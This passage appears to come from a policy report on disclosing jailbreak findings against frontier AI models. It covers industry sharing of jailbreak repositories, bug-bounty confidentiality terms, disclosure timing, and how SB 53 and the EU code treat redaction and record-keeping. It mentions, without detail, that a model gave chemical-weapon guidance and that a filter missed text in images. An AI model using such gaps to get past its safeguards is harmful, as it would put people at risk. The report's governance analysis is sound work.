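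Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange the techniques themselves, including whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A developer can test its own models directly against these jailbreaks, which it couldn't do with a record that gave only the general form of the attack. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or how quickly they act on it.

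The channel also doesn't reach some of the companies that need it most. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July test, was not one of the six members. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, but that would still leave out the many smaller companies that put a text filter in front of someone else's model.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, where a company notifies a public authority after a serious event. It argues that sharing a finding should not by itself create a duty to report it, because companies would then share less. That is plausible, but the arrangement also benefits the members by keeping governments and the public unaware of most of what they share with each other.

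### Bug bounties and confidentiality agreements

Outside researchers have fewer options. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised these agreements in August 2026 for covering far more than the technique. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

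Under such terms, a researcher can't publish even details like those in the model record, such as the form, the block rate and the date of the fix. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta offer less, because they exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

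Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks, opened after the Fable 5 dispute, has looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays nothing for submissions, and the channel covers only jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

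The argument for secrecy is strongest before a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it for powerful jailbreaks, because attackers could use a published technique to collect dangerous information before developers respond. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Secrecy can still be useful after a fix, because one company's repair doesn't protect another company's model, and the maker of a freely downloadable model can't recall copies that people already have.

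Those reasons justify withholding prompts and harmful outputs, but they give much less support for hiding that a gap existed, how large it was or how long the repair took. A company that can suppress those facts indefinitely can advertise the attacks that failed and stay silent about the ones that worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in red teaming and would gain from more public credit, but anyone can check the contract terms they quote.

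Even a general description can reveal too much when the input's format is nearly the whole technique. If a company announces that its filter used to miss text in pictures, attackers will probably try pictures on its competitors. The sensible order is to warn other companies with the same gap, allow a limited time for repairs and then publish.

Secrecy also makes replication harder, more so for some gaps than others. Another team could check the model record by photographing its own fraud requests. But if a gap depended on a rare technique, the team might never try it, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against the original finding. An independent body with access to the sealed file could repeat the test using the original technique.

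Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such a body to receive reports, grade their severity, alert every affected developer and publish statistics once a limited embargo ends. They point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. But a body that stored every developer's unfixed gaps would be a very valuable target for attackers. It could reduce that risk by keeping only the circulating records and leaving each sealed file with the developer, who would run it under supervision when someone disputed a result.

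A company may also have reasons not to write anything down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help someone suing the company prove negligence. A dated record of a severe gap, with a named owner and no fix, is that kind of record. A company that fears lawsuits might leave reports unanswered or describe its findings vaguely. Good record design can't prevent that, though legal duties to document and retain evidence might.

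### What developers may redact and must retain

California's SB 53 and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI companies both let developers keep techniques out of public documents, but the EU code gives the regulator much more information. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The EU code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

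| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of the most advanced models that sign the code |
| What public documents may leave out | Material whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Material that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
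| What the authorities receive | Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | A full report on each model, with test samples, and reports of serious incidents |
| How long developers must keep records | Five years for redacted information | At least five years for incidents, and at least ten years after release for descriptions of tests and safeguards |

SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information and, as far as it safely can, to describe what kind of information it removed and why. But the public part of a large developer's report needs only summaries of its risk assessments. A developer that leaves the technique out of its summary has nothing to redact, so this rule does not appear to require it to keep the prompts.

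SB 53 would rarely apply to a gap like the one in the model record, because it concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A red team's finding is usually not a critical safety incident either, because most of the law's definition requires actual harm. When a developer has to report an incident, it fills in the state's form with the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, none of which requires disclosing the technique. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and starting in 2027 the public will get an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures.

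Under the EU code, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of the model, plus any exchange that materially affects the understanding of a serious risk. The regulator can ask for more samples later. A red team that deleted every prompt after a weapons test could leave its company unable to comply.

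The regulator, the EU's AI Office, receives this report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer can deliver it through a secure channel, and any summary it publishes can omit the samples. If a model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must also investigate which inputs were used and how they got past the safeguards. It has to keep that information for at least five years, even after it fixes the gap.
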